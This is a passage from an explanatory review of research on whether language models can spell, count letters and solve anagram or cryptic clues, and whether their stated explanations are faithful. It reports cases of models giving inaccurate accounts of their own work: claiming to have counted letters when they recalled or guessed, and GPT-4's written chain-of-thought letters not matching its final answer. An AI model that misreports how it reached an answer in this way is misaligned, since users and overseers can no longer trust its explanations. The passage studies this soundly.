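Hiraoka and Inui conclude that embeddings do not fully encode a token's letters. That may be true, but an embedding only has to identify the token, because later layers can store its spelling. A probe would miss spellings stored this way, because it has to work on tokens it never trained on and so finds only patterns that hold across many tokens. The model trained on all of the tokens and could learn each spelling separately.

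Spelling out a word is then closer to recalling its letters than to copying them. Hiraoka and Inui suspect that models learn it as a separate skill, which may not carry over to reversing a word or inserting a letter. ChatGPT's trouble reversing "riedenheit" is consistent with this.

### Right counts inside wrong answers

Counting seems to show the opposite failure, where the information is inside the model but doesn't reach the answer. Datta and colleagues looked inside the models of 2 to 9 billion parameters that had scored close to chance on counts of one, two and three. For each letter, they collected up to 1,000 Wiktionary words for every count, including zero. They then trained simple probes, each with a single layer of weights, to read the count from the model's vectors. No word appeared in both the training and the test set.

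The position of the vector matters because each token's vector in a transformer can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In the prompt "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", the vector at the last token of "distribution" is the earliest that can reflect the whole word. The model produces its answer from the vector at the prompt's last token.

At the word's last token, probes found the right count more than 80 percent of the time in most layers of every model, including when the model then answered wrongly. In Qwen2.5-3B, which Datta and colleagues examined at several positions, probes for the count within single tokens were more than 90 percent accurate in the early layers. Accuracy stayed below 80 percent at the prompt's last token, where the model needed the count, so some information was apparently lost between the word and that point.

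They then examined the late layers with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step to a vector from the middle of the network to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. They tracked how much more probable the model's eventual wrong answer was than the correct one. This gap widened towards the end, and the final layer added about 30 percentage points to it in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7 in LLaMA3.2-3B. Much of the change came from the last layer's *MLP*, the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately, and in Qwen also from its attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens.

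Datta and colleagues conclude that these models often compute the correct count and that late components suppress it. They found the same pattern in the larger and instruction-tuned versions.

### Two ways to test a component

Their evidence also includes an intervention, which needs a finer measure than right or wrong. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each possible next token a raw score, or *logit*. The *logit difference* compares the correct number with its two strongest rivals:

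Δ = score of the correct number − average score of the two leading wrong numbers.

Suppose the correct answer is 2, and the scores are 5.0 for "1", 4.2 for "2" and 2.8 for "3" (invented numbers). The wrong answers have an average score of 3.9, so the difference is 4.2 − 3.9 = 0.3. The model would still answer "1", which has the highest score. A positive difference therefore shows only that the correct answer's score is higher than the average score of the wrong answers.

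*Activation patching* copies a piece of internal state from one run of the model into another. Take "The number of a's in apple is" as the clean prompt and "The number of p's in apple is" as the corrupted one. The researcher runs both, replaces one vector in the corrupted run with the corresponding vector from the clean run, and measures how far the model moves back towards "1", the clean answer. The share restored is

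(Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted).

If Δ is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the patch, the patch has restored half the difference. A negative share means the clean vector moved Δ further from its value in the clean run.

Patching gives stronger evidence than probing because it changes the model's behaviour. Datta and colleagues found that information about the word and the letter moves to later positions from the middle layers onwards, but they found no attention head that specialises in carrying it. One head in Qwen's final layer had a negative effect of around 10 to 15 percent, which fits their account of suppression. However, patching a vector transfers everything it contains about the word and the question. If the answer changes, something in the vector mattered, but not necessarily the count that a probe can read there.

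### Whether the model had counted

The claim that the model computes the right count and then suppresses it has two parts, and the evidence for both is weaker than the probe scores suggest.

The usual check on a probe is a control task, in which the researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and tests whether the probe can learn those labels too. If it can, its success on the real labels may come from memorising. Datta and colleagues left this check out, arguing that no test word appears in training, so memorised words can't help, and that a single layer of weights has little capacity to memorise anyway.

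Separating the training and test words is a good answer to the concern that the probe memorised whole words, but it does less to rule out help from related words. They describe no filter for similar words. When Itzhak and Levy removed near neighbours and words that shared a dictionary form, SpellingBee's scores fell by almost half. Different words can also share tokens. A probe trained on "strawberry" may have learned that the token "berry" goes with two r's, which would help it with "blueberry".

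The probe may also do some of the counting itself. A word's total is the sum of the counts in its tokens, so a vector for "strawberry" might encode one r in "str" and two in "berry" separately, without the model ever having added them. A probe adds weighted numbers, so it could do this addition itself. A control task wouldn't detect this, since the letter information is really in the vector. The probe scores are good evidence that the models have information about letter counts, but they don't show that the models had already computed the total.

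The probes and the models were also tested differently. The models had to choose among one, two and three, with each answer correct equally often. The probes' options varied by letter, and letters that rarely repeat had few options, which made guessing easier. Comparing the probes' accuracy of over 80 percent with the models' 33 percent therefore somewhat overstates the contrast.

### Whether anything suppressed the count

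The widening gap is a poor measure of suppression. Datta and colleagues calculated it for about 100 prompts that the models got wrong, and on a wrong answer the gap must end up positive because the model chose the wrong number. The gap can also widen while the correct answer becomes more likely. If the late layers raise the correct answer, "2", from 5 percent to 25 percent and the wrong answer, "1", from 6 percent to 55 percent, the gap grows from 1 point to 30 even though the correct answer has become five times as likely.

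Qwen's tendency to answer "1" suggests a simpler reading, that the last layers may push towards "1" whatever the word contains. This push would look like suppression of the truth on a word with three i's, but would produce the right answer on a word with one. Separating the two readings would require measuring the late layers on correct answers as well.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) proposes a rival account in which the model's internal count doesn't reach its output. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its final vector with a stored row of numbers for that token. Probes read counts from Qwen3-8B almost perfectly, but the direction in which the count varies was nearly at right angles to the rows for the digits, so moving along it hardly changes any digit's score. The largest cosine between the count direction and a digit row was 0.032, where 1 means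 the same direction and 0 a right angle. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the digit rows look unconnected to the count.

Garcia then retrained only the nine digit rows. When the model had to choose among nine digits, its accuracy at counting named things in a passage rose from 13.7 to 60.7 percent. Character counting improved under this repair too. But when the repaired model could write freely, it never produced the right number. Retraining parts of the attention mechanism worked better, with 83.1 percent correct in free writing. So the digit rows are at most part of the problem, and some of the count fails to arrive where the model needs it, as the weaker probes at the end of Datta and colleagues' prompts also suggest. (Retraining can also teach a model something new, so success afterwards doesn't prove that the skill was there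 all along.)

### Counting apples

Counting a repeated word doesn't require a model to know its spelling, since every item is in the input, but small models still fail. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B a list with "apple" ten times, and it answered 8. Probes could predict the number of apples from every layer after the embedding, with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. However, the probes were trained on only 13 prompts, and each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer, so their predictions may have relied on prompt length instead of a count of the apples.

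Using the logit lens, Venkatesh traced the "8" to one MLP about seven-eighths of the way through the network, and tried disabling it. In the larger Llama-3.2-3B, which answers 14 for ten apples, he replaced the output of a similar MLP with its average on lists of different words. The models then answered:

| Apples in the list | 1B model, unchanged | 1B model, MLP disabled | 3B model, MLP averaged |
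|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

The 3B model is a fairly convincing case of suppression. Without the MLP's usual contribution, its answers follow the length of the list and are never more than one off. The 1B model is not a convincing case, because disabling the MLP never corrected a wrong answer and spoiled the one right answer in the table. Applying the logit lens to the vector entering that layer also gave "12" whether the list had 7 apples or 15, so whatever the probe had found, the model was not about to give the right count even before the MLP.

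Bigger models show a similar gap between what probes recover and what the models answer. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters for the number of words in a list. When the models were wrong, probes recovered the true number 85 to 96 percent of the time, against about 7 percent with shuffled labels. Partly reversing the output of a late MLP corrected 20 to 25 percent of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5 percent in Gemma 27B, which makes much the same mistakes. Across lists of all lengths, the reversal corrected 84 of one Qwen model's answers but made 182 correct answers wrong, which suggests that the MLP does more than suppress correct counts. Ait Hou and colleagues also warn that a high probe score doesn't show that the model's final step uses the same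 information.

### Turning letters back into words

A better way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to remove it and check whether performance suffers. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the reverse of spelling, recovering words from their letters. Three models received ordinary multiple-choice questions with each letter as a separate token. On an easy science test, Gemma-2-9B lost only 3.5 points, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 35.8.

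At each layer, Yang and colleagues compared the vectors at the letters with the embeddings of every token in the vocabulary. They counted a word as recovered if its usual token was among the five best matches anywhere in the question. At the best layer, the models had recovered between 51 and 97 percent of the original tokens, so they were rebuilding words from the letters.

The researchers then subtracted from the vectors the part that pointed towards each recovered word. When they did this from the early layers onwards, the models' answers became much worse. Starting in later layers made little difference, presumably because the models had already used the words. Blocking attention between the letters of the same word in the early layers also reduced both word recovery and accuracy. Datta and colleagues did not run an equivalent test, which would remove only the decoded letter count and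 check whether the answers change.

This experiment used questions about science and common sense, so it doesn't show how models count letters. But it gives reason to doubt that a model will work letter by letter just because its input is split into letters. A model that receives "s t r a w b e r r y" may rebuild "strawberry" within a few layers and answer from information it has stored about the word. The explanation "I went through the letters you typed" could then be false even though every letter was in the input.

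### What remains of "cannot know"

Models that read tokens can still have information about letters, so "it cannot know the letters" is wrong as a general claim. Even models with a few hundred million parameters have some information about spelling in their embeddings, and LLaMA3-8B can produce nearly all the letters of a token on request. To use the claim against a particular model, a critic would have to show that the model lacks information about the letters in question, and neither a failed probe nor the tokenizer can show that.

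But a model can have information about a word's letters and still explain its answer falsely. For example, Qwen2.5-3B might answer that "distribution" has one i and add, "I counted the i's." A probe might well find the correct count of three in its vectors, but that wouldn't show that the model counted correctly and then misreported the result. This model answers "1" for nearly every word, and an answer that stays the same whatever the letters are is unlikely to come from counting them.

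When a model's answers do vary with the letters, it is harder to test whether the model uses its internal information about them. A researcher would have to change that information and check that the answer changes to match, while controlling for whatever else the change disturbs. This requires access to the model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for most of the commercial models whose explanations people read.

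## What errors in spelling and counting depend on

Outsiders usually have to judge a model's explanations by its answers. Suppose a model miscounts the r's in a word and says it went through the letters one by one. The mistake doesn't prove that the model never had access to the letters, because tokenization may not have caused it. The model might have had the letters and lost count, misunderstood the instructions, or given the number it gives for nearly every word.

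If tokenization causes errors in spelling and counting, models should do better when they are given words letter by letter. Researchers have tested this by splitting up words for existing models and by training new models on single letters. They have also checked whether the words that models get right are tokenized differently from the words they get wrong. The results conflict, partly because the studies used different tasks.

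### Which words models get wrong

Uzan and Pinter (2026) studied the mistakes of seven models on *CharBench*, a benchmark released in 2025 and published at the AAAI conference the next year. They drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large text collection and turned them into questions. In the counting tasks, a model must say how often a letter occurs (four times for s in "mississippi") or how many different letters a word has (five in "balloon"). In the indexing tasks, it must give the position of a letter's first or last occurrence, counting from zero, so the first e in "cheese" is at position 2.

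The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral 7B and two large Llama 3 models, all now old. They were prompted to answer with only a number, which left no room to spell the word out. Their accuracy averaged 50.3 percent. They did best at counting a given letter (77.3 percent) and worst at finding a letter's last position (32.4 percent).

Uzan and Pinter then correlated the answers' correctness with properties of the words. A negative correlation means accuracy falls as the property increases.

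| Property | Counting a letter, average of models | Counting a letter, GPT-4o | First position, GPT-4o | Last position, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | −0.307 | −0.340 | −0.170 | −0.126 |
| Word length | −0.209 | −0.099 | −0.136 | −0.180 |
| Number of tokens | −0.048 | 0.009 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Length of the token containing the letter | – | – | −0.245 | −0.259 |

Errors in counting a letter depended more on how often it occurred (the true count) than on the number of tokens, which made almost no difference. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, whose accuracy fell as words got longer and hardly depended on the true count. Even the stronger correlations are modest. For GPT-4o, the correlation between the true count and accuracy was −0.340, which when squared means that the true count accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in whether the model was right.

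Errors on higher counts can come from guessing or from imperfect counting, and the difference matters to someone checking an explanation. If a model answers "1" whenever it is unsure, it will be wrong more often on higher counts, and an explanation that it counted will be false. A model that does count, but misses each occurrence with a probability of 5 percent, will be right 95 percent of the time when the letter occurs once and 0.95³, or 86 percent, of the time when it occurs three times. Both models would undercount, as Uzan and Pinter report models tend to do on this task. But for a word with three r's, the guessing model would answer "1", while the counting model's wrong answers would nearly all be "2". Recording which wrong number a model gives therefore helps a tester tell the two apart.

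The weak correlation with the number of tokens is only limited evidence against the tokenization theory. Most of these strings presumably reached the models as multi-letter tokens, so the study mainly compares strings tokenized this way with each other. Splitting a word into more tokens also leaves fewer letters in each token but gives the model more tokens to combine, and these effects may cancel out.

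Other studies do find that the number of tokens has some effect. Datta and colleagues report that their smaller models counted letters less accurately in words with more tokens. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 39 model configurations on word puzzles and separated the effect of the number of tokens from that of word length. Performance had a correlation of −0.446 with word length after controlling for the number of tokens, but only −0.110 with the number of tokens after controlling for length.

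Tokenization seems to matter more for indexing than for counting. GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". To find the last r, a model could add the lengths of the first two tokens, 3 and 2, to the letter's position inside "berry", which is 3 counting from zero, and get 8. Counting the r's doesn't require these positions. A longer token has more positions that a model could confuse, and GPT-4o's indexing got worse as the token containing the letter got longer. No other property that Uzan and Pinter measured had a stronger correlation with GPT-4o's accuracy on the indexing tasks.

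That wasn't true of the models on average. On the last-position task, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.3-70B were right much more often when the letter was near the end of the word. Models generally gave positions that were too high on this task, so these three may often have guessed a position near the end. A model has to be fairly good at a task before we can learn much about tokens from its mistakes.

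### Splitting words into letters

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested the tokenization theory more directly. They split the word in each question into single-character tokens and left the rest of the question in ordinary tokens. They expected this to improve accuracy noticeably if tokenization caused the failures. The nine models they tested, all from 2024 or slightly earlier, were GPT-4o and eight open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1 and Mistral 7B. Accuracy stayed similar or got worse. Putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters also didn't help all of the models. Xu and Ma concluded that tokenization does not cause the failures.

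Their letter-counting questions were not well suited to testing this. They took 500 words and chose a random letter from each, and the chosen letter appeared in its word only 1.22 times on average. Since every count was at least 1, at least 78 percent of the correct answers must have been "1". A program that always answered "1" would have beaten all eight open models, which scored between 27.2 and 60.8 percent with ordinary tokens, and might have matched GPT-4o's 82.4 percent. The open models' errors were mostly not due to losing track of repeated letters.

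Accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Llama 3's accuracy ranged from 22.4 to 55.4 percent over six versions of the same question. Xu and Ma rule out wording as the cause of the failures because no version helped consistently. Still, variation this large makes it hard to interpret a difference of a few points between two kinds of tokens. When they asked GPT-4o how many different letters a word has, it scored 89.2 percent with the original question and 52.8 percent with a version that asked for only a number, probably because that version stopped it from spelling the word first. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o came close to 100 percent on all four of their tasks.

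In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) later got the opposite result on letter counting. They asked Llama-3.1-8B how many times the most common letter in a word occurs, using words of 5 to 10 characters that are normally a single token. Splitting the input into single characters raised accuracy from 66.5 to 73.5 percent. The model probably had more to count than in Xu and Ma's test, which asked about random letters.

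The letters helped, but the model still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong with every letter in its input. Tokenization may explain more than 7 points of the errors, because Llama-3.1-8B had learned to read ordinary tokens and wasn't used to words split into single characters. The same change lowered its scores on 19 of the 20 general benchmarks that Zheng and colleagues tried. For a model like this, the change in score reflects the benefit of having the letters minus the harm from the unfamiliar format, so a result near zero, like Xu and Ma's, doesn't show that the benefit is zero.

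### Knowing the spelling but failing to use it

The evidence that tokenization causes errors is stronger when a model has to change a word's letters. In *CUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) tested 13 open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral, Aya, Command-R and DBRX families. Most of the tasks used the 1,000 most frequent English words of at least three letters, which tokenizers usually keep whole. The models were very good at spelling these words out, but much worse at saying whether a word contains a given letter and at inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters. For example, swapping the t and the r in "there" should give "rhete".

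Edman and colleagues tested whether the models failed at letter tasks because they misunderstood the instructions. They gave the models the same tasks with words in place of letters, such as swapping "the" and "is" in "the sky is blue". The models did far better with words, which suggests that they understood the instructions. The gap was largest for Command-R+, which was 72.8 points more accurate at inserting words than at inserting letters.

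They also repeated the letter tasks with random strings of consonants. Tokenizers have no long tokens for a string like "fxqg", so they split these strings into tokens averaging 1.6 characters, compared with 5.4 for the real words. The models did at least as well on the random strings as on the real words in every task except joining spelled-out letters, where they sometimes produced a real word instead, such as "conquer" for "c q n r w". Models normally receive random strings as short tokens, so this test, unlike Xu and Ma's forced tokens, didn't present the input in an unusual format.

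That last mistake suggests a rival explanation, though. Models may fail to write "rhete" because they are in the habit of writing real words, and a random string doesn't trigger the habit. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, provide a way to test this. They trained pairs of models on about the same amount of text. One model in each pair read ordinary tokens, and the other read bytes, the units in which computers store text, with one byte for each English letter. Both then practised tasks like those in CUTE. For the largest pair, with about 3 billion parameters each, the percentages of correct answers were:

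| Task | Token model, real words | Token model, random strings | Byte model, real words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling out | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Deleting a letter | 41.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Inserting a letter | 31.5 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| Swapping letters | 18.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 |

The token model could swap letters, since it usually did so correctly in random strings. The byte model had also learned to write from ordinary text, so it should have had the same tendency to write real words, yet it made no mistakes in swapping their letters. The token model therefore most likely failed on real words because it received them in longer tokens. However, the byte model also does more computation on the same text, because it reads more units, and its training method differed slightly. The token model's accuracy at swapping letters in real words rose from 4.0 percent at 200 million parameters to 18.0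 percent at 3 billion, so the gap may be much smaller in the largest models. Wang and colleagues did not test counting.

Errors also depend on training. *Bolmo* (2025) describes converting an existing model, Olmo 3, to read bytes. Olmo 3 originally scored 56.9 on CUTE. More training with its usual tokens, including a small amount of spelling and editing exercises, raised this to 72.9. The byte version, with the same extra training, scored 78.6, so most of the improvement came without changing the tokenizer.

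Direct access to letters can be almost useless for editing without enough training. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) reports that a byte model spelled out 97.3 percent of words correctly but inserted letters correctly in only 7.8 percent, slightly fewer than a comparable token model (9.6 percent). The byte model was just as bad at inserting whole words into sentences (6.5 percent), so its trouble with letters probably came from not having learned to follow the instruction, rather than from how it reads them.

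### Lengths that models may have memorized

A model can sometimes do well on a letter task without using the letters. Saha and colleagues suspected that models do this when giving word lengths. They ranked English words by frequency and took 1,000 from each of three ranges: the top 5,000 (common), around rank 50,000 (medium) and ranks 95,000 to 100,000 (rare). Every model they tested gave the lengths of common words more accurately than those of rare ones.

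If a model had memorized word lengths, it should do best on the most common words, whereas how common a word is shouldn't matter much if the model counted letters. Rare words might also be longer, but length can't explain why gibberish with the same lengths as the real words lowered Llama 3 70B's score from 99.6 to 87.5 percent.

This suggests that Llama 3 70B remembers some lengths, but it must also be doing something else, because no website lists the lengths of random strings and the model still got seven out of eight right. It might add up the lengths of tokens, or it might count letters in both real words and random strings but know the spelling of common words better. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because random strings are both less familiar than real words and split into more tokens.

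A better comparison would match rare words with invented strings that have the same length and the same number of tokens. If the model still did worse on the invented strings, the number of tokens could not be the reason. Even then, the model might have learned the spelling of the real words' tokens better. Saha and colleagues think that proving memorization would require changing the training data, which they lacked the resources to do. One could, for instance, remove every statement of certain words' lengths from one copy of a training text, train one model on each version, and compare the models on those words.

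### Different tokens for the same text

All of these experiments depend on knowing which tokens the model received, and the visible text doesn't always show that. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) gives the example of "unbelievable". One tokenizer's vocabulary contains the whole word as token 66917, but also contains "un", "bel" and "ievable" as tokens 602, 8145 and 179086. Either sequence appears on screen as "unbelievable", but the model receives one vector for the first and three for the second.

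A tokenizer normally splits the same text the same way every time. But a model generates its output one token at a time, so it can write "un", "bel" and "ievable" even if "unbelievable" was a single token in the prompt. Those three tokens then become part of its input for predicting what comes next. So when the user and the model both write "unbelievable", the network may receive the word as different tokens.

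Ayoobi and colleagues looked for such cases by asking open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to replace marked words in news articles. In more than 11,000 attempts, the models sometimes returned the same word made up of different tokens. The researchers call this a "phantom edit" and think the model treats the change of tokens as a real replacement. When they blocked the tokens involved, these cases mostly disappeared and the models made more real replacements.

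The results could also mean that the model simply failed to replace the word and was not confused about tokens. In about 72 percent of the phantom edits by Gemma3-4B, one token replaced another single token, and the researchers attribute this mainly to pairs such as "February" with and without a space in front. They had marked the words with square brackets, and a word directly after a bracket has no space in front of it. If the model dropped the brackets and copied the word, the token could change automatically.

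The study didn't include any letter tasks, so it doesn't show that alternative tokens cause spelling or counting mistakes. But they would be useful for testing explanations of open models. A researcher could give a model "unbelievable" as one token and then as three, and ask both times how many e's it has. The letters are the same, so if the answer changes, it depends on something else, and the explanation "I counted the e's" is incomplete at best. A model that correctly answers three both times may still have recalled the number instead of counting. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, so researchers would have many versions to try.

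### Choosing test items

Tokenization is a likely cause of error when a small or medium-sized model swaps, inserts or deletes letters in ordinary words, and probably contributes when a model has to give a letter's position inside a long token. It is a less certain cause of wrong letter counts, which also come from habitual answers and lapses in counting. It seems to matter little when a model spells out a common word, since models usually get this right.

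Tokenization is a poor explanation for errors in counting the items in a list. Ait Hou and colleagues found that every model they tested was more accurate on lists of random strings than on lists of ordinary words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though each random string in their longer lists had about four times as many tokens as a word. A model that miscounts a list may give a false account of how it counted, but knowing how its tokenizer works doesn't help to show that the account is false.

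Swapping letters has an advantage over counting them as a way to check explanations. A model can guess that a word has one r, or remember that "strawberry" has three, but it is unlikely to guess that swapping the t and r in "there" gives "rhete", and it has probably never seen "rhete" as an answer. A correct swap is therefore good evidence that the model used information about the letters, while a correct count is much weaker evidence, especially if most of the answers in the test are "1". Counting tests should include each answer equally often.

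A tester should compare a failed letter swap with other swaps before counting it against a model's explanation. Suppose a model is asked to swap the t and the r in "there", answers "there", and says that it exchanged the two letters. The tester can then ask it to swap two words in a sentence and two letters in a random string. If it fails at both, it may not have understood the task. If it succeeds at both but keeps failing on ordinary words, it probably has trouble accessing the letters inside their tokens, and its claim to have exchanged them becomes doubtful. The prompts should use the same wording in every test because wording affected Llama 3 so much.

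The tester also has to control whether the model can write before it answers. *SubTokenTest* (2026) reports that large reasoning models partly overcome their difficulties with letters, but only by writing a great many tokens. If a model spells the word correctly and then answers wrongly, the mistake isn't due to its tokens hiding the letters. For some commercial models, it is also hard to find out how the question is split into tokens. Uzan and Pinter left several leading models out of CharBench because the models' developers restricted access to the tokenizers. The same restriction makes it hard to attribute those models' mistakes to their tokens.

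## Whether the stated wordplay affects the answer

A correct letter swap is good evidence that a model used the letters, but a cryptic clue can be solved from either its definition or its wordplay. In the BERT clue, "Confused, Bret makes a language model (4)", the definition is "a language model" and the rest is wordplay. "Confused" is the *indicator*, a word that tells the solver what to do with the letters, in this case rearrange them. "Bret" supplies the letters, and the number gives the answer's length. Setters nearly always put the definition at the beginning or end of a clue, but nothing marks the boundary between it and the wordplay.

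Anagrams are one of roughly 15 major clue types. "Language model in somber text (4)" hides BERT across two words, while "Model Sesame Street character (4)" gives two definitions without any wordplay. When a clue has wordplay, the wordplay should give the same answer as the definition, so a human solver who has found both can be confident of being right.

The same redundancy makes a model's explanation hard to check, because the model can answer from the definition and still cite a correct anagram. Some clues don't even require understanding the definition. *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords* describes a program that solved 6.1 percent of clues just by finding old clues with similar wording and reusing their answers.

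Using the letters doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *Darmok* (Chatterjee, 2026), a paper about an automated crossword solver, gives the clue "Ropes tied tight and put down again (9)". Both of the solver's main models proposed REPOSITED, an anagram of "ropes tied". The correct answer, REDEPOSIT, is also an anagram of "ropes tied", and only the definition ("put down again") distinguishes the two.

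To find out which route a model took, a researcher can change one part of the clue and leave the other alone.

### Swapping the name

Rozner and colleagues did this with T5, an older Google language model that they had trained on cryptic clues from *The Guardian*. They used a list of 18,000 first names to search the clues held back from training, and found 27 that require an anagram of a first name. They then made ten versions of each clue with the name's letters scrambled and ten with a different name of the same length, leaving the definition unchanged. A scrambled name such as "Treb" has the letters the solver needs but isn't a familiar name, while a replacement such as "John" is familiar but has the wrong letters.

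| Name in the clue | Example | Clues solved (%) | Letters shared with the name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bret | 33.3 | 51.2 |
| Scrambled | Treb | 25.2 | 51.0 |
| Replaced | John | 7.0 | 31.4 |

If T5 had used only the definition, it should have done about equally well on all three versions. Replacing the name eliminated most of its correct answers, so something about the name mattered.

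T5 might have solved these clues without using the letters, if it had learned from other clues that "Bret" tends to go with BERT, as "cream" goes with "strawberry". This is a serious possibility because crosswords reuse answers and T5 relied heavily on answers in its training set. It solved 16.0 percent of all the held-back clues but only 3.0 percent of those whose answers were missing from that set. Scrambling the names tests whether T5 relied on such associations, because changing "Bret" to "Treb" should break any link with the name as a word. T5 still solved 25.2 percent of the clues with scrambled names, over three times as many as with the wrong letters.

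The last column shows how many letters T5's proposed answers, right or wrong, shared with the name it was given. Scrambling lowered accuracy by 8 points but left this overlap almost unchanged. A correct answer shares all its letters with the name, so replacing the lost correct answers with unrelated words should have lowered the overlap by five or six points, assuming the figures describe one answer per clue. T5 apparently kept producing words with many of the right letters even when its answers were wrong.

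The 31.4 percent for replaced names is harder to interpret, because T5 may have partly followed the new letters or ignored them. A model that always followed the letters would have offered words made from "John", and the overlap would have stayed near 51 percent. But the definition still pointed to BERT, which shares no letters with "John", and often no word can fit both the definition and the new letters. Unrelated words also share some letters by chance, and Rozner and colleagues don't report how many.

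The sample is only 27 clues, so a success rate of 33.3 percent means nine correct answers, which is compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 52 percent. Ten variants of one clue are also not ten independent tests. The difference between 33.3 and 25.2 percent could easily be noise, but the drop from 25.2 to 7.0 percent, or from 68 to 19 correct answers out of 270, is more convincing. Still, the associations of "John" might have distracted T5 for reasons unrelated to spelling. A scrambled replacement such as "Nohj" would have separated the effect of spelling from the effect of those associations.

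T5 gave answers without explanations, so the experiment could not test whether explanations were faithful. It does show that the wordplay affected many of T5's answers, probably in large part because of the letters in the name.

### Rearranging letters or recognising a word

Rozner and colleagues also trained T5 on unscrambling by itself, such as turning "etalp" into "petal". T5 solved 63.8 percent of the test items when they split the examples between training and testing at random, but 3.7 percent when they made sure no test answer began with the same two letters as any training answer.

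When the researchers trained T5 to copy its input under the same strict division, it got 100 percent, which rules out a general inability to produce words it had never produced in training. But a model that has never seen an unscrambled word start with "pe" might still learn to avoid such words when unscrambling.

T5 seems to have learned to recognise which of its practised words a set of letters belonged to. It had to use the letters to do this and couldn't rely on plain memorisation, because "petal" has 120 arrangements and T5 would usually have met a different one in training. But it had not learned a procedure for rearranging letters that works on any word. "I tried the letters in different orders until they made a word" would therefore probably be a false account of its successes, and "These letters belong to a word I know" would be closer.

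Adding a definition, as in "etalp | flower part", raised the scores to 79.4 percent on the random division and 12.4 percent on the strict one. T5 therefore used both the letters and the meaning, and an explanation that mentioned only one of them would often be incomplete.

Training on scrambled words with definitions also helped T5 solve real anagram clues. Its accuracy on them rose from 13.7 to 21.4 percent, even though its accuracy on all clues fell from 15.7 to 13.1 percent. A model that got its answers from definitions would not be expected to improve on anagrams in particular.

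### Written steps that don't spell the answer

T5 never wrote down its working, but models do in the letter task that Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. The task uses a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of three, "CAT" becomes "FDW". The researchers asked GPT-4 to decode seven-letter strings by writing out each letter in turn and then the whole word.

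They used this task because it separates three things that could produce a right answer:

- *Probability*: the model favours likely words, so it should do better when the answer is "mariner" than when it is "xcbrouw".
- *Memorisation*: the model does better on versions of the task that are common in its training text. A shift of 13 is by far the most common, because internet forums use it to hide spoilers.
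- *Noisy reasoning*: the model works through the steps but sometimes slips, so larger shifts should cause more errors. A shift of 25 should be easy again, because moving one place forward undoes it.

GPT-4 showed all three patterns. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew towards 12, jumped at 13, and recovered for the largest shifts. At a shift of 13, it decoded 70 percent of common words and 26 percent of nonsense strings. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B behaved similarly.

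Since each step yields one letter, anyone can join up the letters and compare them with the final answer. For 100 strings of each kind, GPT-4's results were:

| Written letters | Final answer | Common words, shift 4 | Common words, shift 13 | Nonsense, shift 4 | Nonsense, shift 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 19 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 34 | 55 | 1 | 19 |
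| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 29 | 78 | 65 |

GPT-4 decoded 70 common words correctly at a shift of 13, but for 55 of them it had written the wrong letters before giving the right answer. For example, it might write S, T, A, Z and then answer STAY. At a shift of 4, it wrote all the right letters for 21 nonsense strings but then gave a different, incorrect answer for 14 of them.

This is direct evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because the working implies that the answer is the written letters joined together, and often it isn't. But the written letters still affected the answer. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter, its accuracy fell to about the same level as with no working, which was zero for most shifts. S, T, A, Z has one wrong letter, but it narrows the possibilities enough for a model that tends to produce real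 words to answer STAY.

Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at a shift of 13, GPT-4 could also sometimes go straight from the coded text to the answer because it had seen so much text in this cipher. That would explain why it recovered from wrong letters more often at a shift of 13 than at 4, and why it did so even for 19 nonsense strings, where a preference for likely words should not have helped.

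A model's explanation can therefore be right that the model decoded the letters one by one but wrong that they spell the answer. An anagram explanation can also be only partly true. A model might use some of the letters to narrow down the candidates, use the definition to choose among them, and then write as if the letters alone had determined the answer.

### When the explanation comes first

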